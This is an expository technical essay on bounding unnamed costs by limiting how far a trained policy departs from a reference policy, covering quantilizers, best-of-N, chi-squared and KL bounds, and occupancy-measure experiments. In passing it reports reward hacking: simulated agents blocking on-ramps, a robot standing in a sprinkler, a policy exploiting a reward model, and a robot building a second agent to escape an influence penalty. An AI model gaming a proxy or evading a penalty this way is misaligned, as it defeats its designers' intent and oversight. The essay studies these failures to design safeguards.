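An invariant penalty still covers only the costs that its designer thought of. Designers can instead limit how far the trained policy may move from a trusted reference policy. An optimizer can raise the average cost only by making costly outputs more common, so limiting such changes limits how much any cost can rise, including costs that nobody has named. The strength of this guarantee depends on how the designer measures the distance between policies.

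### A cap on how much more likely any output becomes

Under the simplest limit, no output may become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. For any cost $c(y)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,c(y) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c]$$

The expected cost grows at most $1/q$ times, whatever $c$ is.

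Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent with this property, called a quantilizer. It ranks the reference policy's possible actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, weighted by how likely the reference policy is to take each. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the reference policy's when $q = 0.1$, and at most 100 times when $q = 0.01$.

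Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among 100 plans, and only the plan with the highest score has a hidden cost, which is 50. The reference policy's expected cost is 0.5. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring plan incurs a cost of 50. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ takes that plan one time in ten, so its expected cost is 5.

Taylor also proved that no policy with this guarantee gets a higher expected score than the quantilizer. A policy that makes some action more than $1/q$ times as likely loses the guarantee, because all the hidden cost might lie in that action. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* adds that subtracting points for unusual actions gives no such guarantee, because an agent that maximizes the adjusted score still tends to settle on one fixed action.

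Developers already use a method similar to the quantilizer, called best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. An answer has only $N$ chances to appear, so it can become at most $N$ times as likely as in a single sample. Best-of-10 therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$, but it gets slightly less reward, with its answer ranking on average at about the 91st percentile of the reference policy's answers instead of the 95th.

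The cap also applies to Armstrong's robot, which escapes a penalty on its influence by building a second agent. If the reference policy would almost never build one, a capped policy will rarely build one either, and nobody has to define what counts as a subagent. MIRI makes a similar point about an agent that might hand its task to a maximizer.

The guarantee requires that hidden costs are never negative. Suppose half the plans carry a hidden harm of 10 and the other half a hidden benefit of 10. The reference policy's expected cost is zero, but if the top tenth contains only harmful plans, the quantilizer's expected cost is 10. A designer can apply the bound to the harms alone, but must allow separately for any benefits the new policy gives up. If the designer knows only the average of harms and benefits together, and neither has a limit, only an exact copy of the reference policy has a guarantee.

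### The chi-squared bound

The chi-squared divergence adds up squared changes in probability and gives more weight to changes in rare outputs:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Let $\bar c$ be the expected cost under the reference policy. Both policies' probabilities add up to one, so subtracting $\bar c$ from every cost leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged:

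$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] - \bar c = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}} \cdot \sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,\big(c(y) - \bar c\big)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together. Here those sums are the divergence and the variance of the cost, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] - \bar c \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \cdot \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(c)}$$

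If the cost has a standard deviation of 3 under the reference policy and the divergence is 4, the expected cost can rise by at most 6. This bound holds for both positive and negative costs, but the designer has to know the variance as well as the average.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the same argument to show when optimizing a proxy is safe. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and let $\Delta$ be the improvement in each, measured in standard deviations. Then

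$$\Delta_{\mathrm{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\mathrm{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The factor $1 - r^2$ is the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward does not explain. Suppose the divergence is 1 and the proxy has improved by 0.9. The true reward has then improved by at least 0.375 if its correlation with the proxy is 0.8, but it may have fallen by as much as 0.18 if the correlation is 0.3.

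The same formula gives the best penalty strength, which is proportional to $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, so a weaker proxy needs a stronger penalty. But nobody can measure $r$ exactly without the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any $r$ between 0 and 1, there are cases where a better policy exists but the right-hand side never rises above zero. In those cases, the bound rules out a loss but doesn't show how to find the better policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

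### When a KL limit bounds the cost

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty also gives a bound on costs. If one puts the cost in place of the reward and sets the coefficient to $1/s$, the highest value that any policy can reach is $\frac{1}{s}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{sc}]$. Every policy therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \le \frac{1}{s}\left(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{sc}\big]\right) \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

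The bound is useful only if the average of $e^{sc}$ is finite for some $s$, which requires a light tail. Catastrophic Goodhart arises when the tail is heavy. Kwa and colleagues note that a model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so strictly speaking no tail is heavy. Even so, if the worst text has a high enough cost, the bound is finite but far too high to be useful.

For a cost that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best choice of $s$ limits the rise in expected cost to $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. A KL divergence of 2 nats therefore allows a rise of two standard deviations. A policy that shifts the whole distribution by that much has a chi-squared divergence of about 54, for which the chi-squared bound allows a rise of 7.3 standard deviations. KL gives the tighter bound when the designer knows that costs are normal, but the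 costs that worry designers most are usually rare and extreme.

### One rare outcome under three limits

The three measures differ greatly on a rare outcome, even when they nearly agree on a common one:

| Change in probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action, from one in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Two synonyms, from 50–50 to 70–30 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.4 |

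A limit on chi-squared or on the largest ratio can allow the new choice of words while excluding the harmful action, which a KL limit cannot do.

The limits also differ in how much expected cost they allow as a disaster becomes rarer and worse. In the next table, the expected cost under the reference policy is always 1, and each entry is the highest expected cost the limit allows.

| Limit | One in a million, cost of a million | One in 100 million, cost of 100 million |
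|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chi-squared of 1 | 1,001 | 10,001 |
| KL of 0.082 nats | 10,000 | 660,000 |

To apply the ratio cap, a designer needs to know only the average cost under the reference policy. The chi-squared bound also depends on the variance, and the KL bound depends on the whole tail of the cost distribution. A ratio cap of $1/q$ also limits the other two measures, to $1/q - 1$ for chi-squared and $\log(1/q)$ for KL, which are 9 and 2.3 when $q$ is 0.1. The reverse is not true, since the ratio can be enormous even when the KL divergence is small.

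### Why the limit should cover states

The policies discussed so far produce one output at a time. An agent that acts over many steps also changes the situations it will face later, so Laidlaw and colleagues limit the divergence between occupancy measures. An occupancy measure describes how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps given less weight.

Their simulated diabetes patient shows why it is not enough to limit how far each action departs from the reference policy. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step stays close to it in its actions. But the shortfall accumulates, and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A limit on how far the visited states depart from the reference policy's states restricts this change directly.

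Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement over the reference policy. Their counterexample has a good state that the agent leaves with a small probability at each step. If the policy raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the KL divergence is only about 0.0004 nats per step, but the average stay falls from 1,000 steps to 500.

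They tested the idea in the diabetes simulator and three other simulated control problems, each with a flawed proxy:

- In traffic control, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. Without a limit, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so that highway traffic moved freely while the cars behind them waited.
- In pandemic control, the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
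- In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes, but the proxy also paid it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared to be watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, where higher is better.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no limit | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 | 2.35 |
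| KL on actions | −1,330 | −12.20 | −73,400 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1,290 | −12.29 | −74,800 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1,250 | −11.73 | −48,900 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 | 8.54 |

All four limits prevented the collapse that followed unrestricted training. Including states mattered most for glucose, where a limit that included them achieved 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward. The same limit achieved only 11 per cent in the pandemic simulation. Chi-squared did better than KL in every column when both covered states and actions. But when they covered states alone, KL did better in the pandemic simulation, at −10.24 compared with −10.68.

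The figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best coefficient for each method, which a designer could not identify without the true reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that limits on occupancy worked over a wider range of coefficients than limits on actions. Occupancy limits are also harder to apply, because no formula gives the occupancy measure in such environments. Instead, a second network learns to tell the two policies' states apart, and training uses its output to estimate the ratio between their occupancy measures.

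### Tests in language models

The two kinds of limit are the same for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because the policy doesn't affect which prompt it receives and the whole answer counts as one action. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the limits to differ once developers trained models over many turns or with tools.

Their chatbot experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training with no limit lowered this to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty raised the score to 16.81, and training with the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. This gap of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds under KL (0.27), though larger than that under chi-squared (0.07). The larger reward model is also an imperfect standard, since the team found that a policy could exploit it too.

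Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applied a chi-squared limit without any training. Their method draws answers from a finished model and accepts each with a probability that depends on its reward. It aims for the policy

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left(0, \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the chi-squared policy makes no answer more than 11 times as likely. The KL policy can make one up to about 22,000 times as likely. In this setting, a chi-squared penalty also provides a ratio cap.

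Huang and colleagues prove that their method has the best possible guarantee, up to a constant factor, given the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's answers. The guarantee for best-of-N gets worse as $N$ grows, because with more draws the selected answer is more likely to be one whose score is far too high.

They compared best-of-N with the chi-squared method, using Phi-3-Mini and four reward models, on school mathematics, harder mathematics, and knowledge questions. The chi-squared method had the higher average accuracy in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many differences were not statistically significant. The clearest difference was on school mathematics with the weakest reward model, where picking the best of 8,192 answers lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to Phi-3-Mini alone, while the chi-squared method barely changed it. The comparison favoured the chi-squared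 method, since the team tuned $\beta$ but kept $N$ at its highest value. They suspect that the differences were small because each answer was simply right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N does nearly as well in that case.

Both studies measured the true reward or accuracy. Neither checked whether the limits restrained faults outside that measure, such as overconfidence, so the evidence that these limits protect against unnamed costs in language models is still mainly theoretical.

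### Objections and replies

A limit relative to a harmful reference policy permits harm, because the guarantee is a multiple of that policy's own hidden cost. A designer has to assume some value for that cost. *when to use quantilization* defends the assumption by arguing that people who specify a reward may forget some failures, but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. This defence is weaker when the reference policy is a model of people, because the model may give some probability to actions that no person would take. The cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose would help here as well, because a ratio cap relative to that imitator is also a cap relative to the people, under the same assumption as before.

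Caps on single steps multiply over a sequence. If each token may become 1.1 times as likely, a particular text of 100 tokens may become almost 14,000 times as likely. Suppose a disaster takes ten unusual steps in a row, each of which the reference policy takes one time in ten. The reference policy causes the disaster once in ten billion attempts, but a quantilizer that chooses each step separately with $q = 0.1$ could cause it every time. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A designer can avoid the problem by capping the whole sequence, as best-of-N does when it compares finished answers. The disaster would then happen at most once in a billion attempts. Separate conversations are less of a problem. If each one's cost depends only on what happens in it, the total expected cost is still at most ten times the reference policy's.

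Tight limits also reduce the reward a policy can reach. A cap limits rare successes as well as rare disasters, so if the reference policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a cap of 10 keeps the trained model's success rate at or below 1 per cent. Training the reference policy until it solves the problem one time in ten would remove that restriction, but the designer would then have to trust the new reference policy. Some of the loss is avoidable. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward that any policy can reach at each level of KL divergence, and best-of-N came close to it for every $N$ in the paper's experiments. A designer who already accepts a certain KL divergence can therefore add a ratio cap and lose little additional reward.

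How tight to make the cap depends on how much reward a looser one would bring. Suppose the reference policy's hidden cost averages 1 point. With $q = 0.1$, the average could rise to 10, so the worst-case total improves only if the top tenth of answers score over 9 points more than the average answer. Lowering $q$ to 0.01 could raise the average cost to 100, so it would have to bring over 90 more points of reward. *When to use quantilization* concludes that for many reward functions, copying the reference policy has the best guarantee.

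The rate of rare disasters under the reference policy is hard to estimate. If 100,000 sampled answers contain no disaster, the true rate could still be about three in 100,000, at 95 per cent confidence. A cap of 10 would then allow up to 300 disasters a day in a service that answers a million requests a day. The variance for a chi-squared bound is even harder to estimate. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring and a cost of a million, 100,000 samples will most likely contain none, and the measured standard deviation will be zero when the true one is about 1,000.

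The ratio cap holds even if nobody knows the reference policy's disaster rate, but it doesn't show that this rate was low enough. If the reference policy is already in use, its records may be the best evidence. If it has handled 100 million similar requests without a disaster, the estimated upper limit on its disaster rate falls to about three in 100 million, and a cap of 10 would allow roughly one disaster every three days in the same service.
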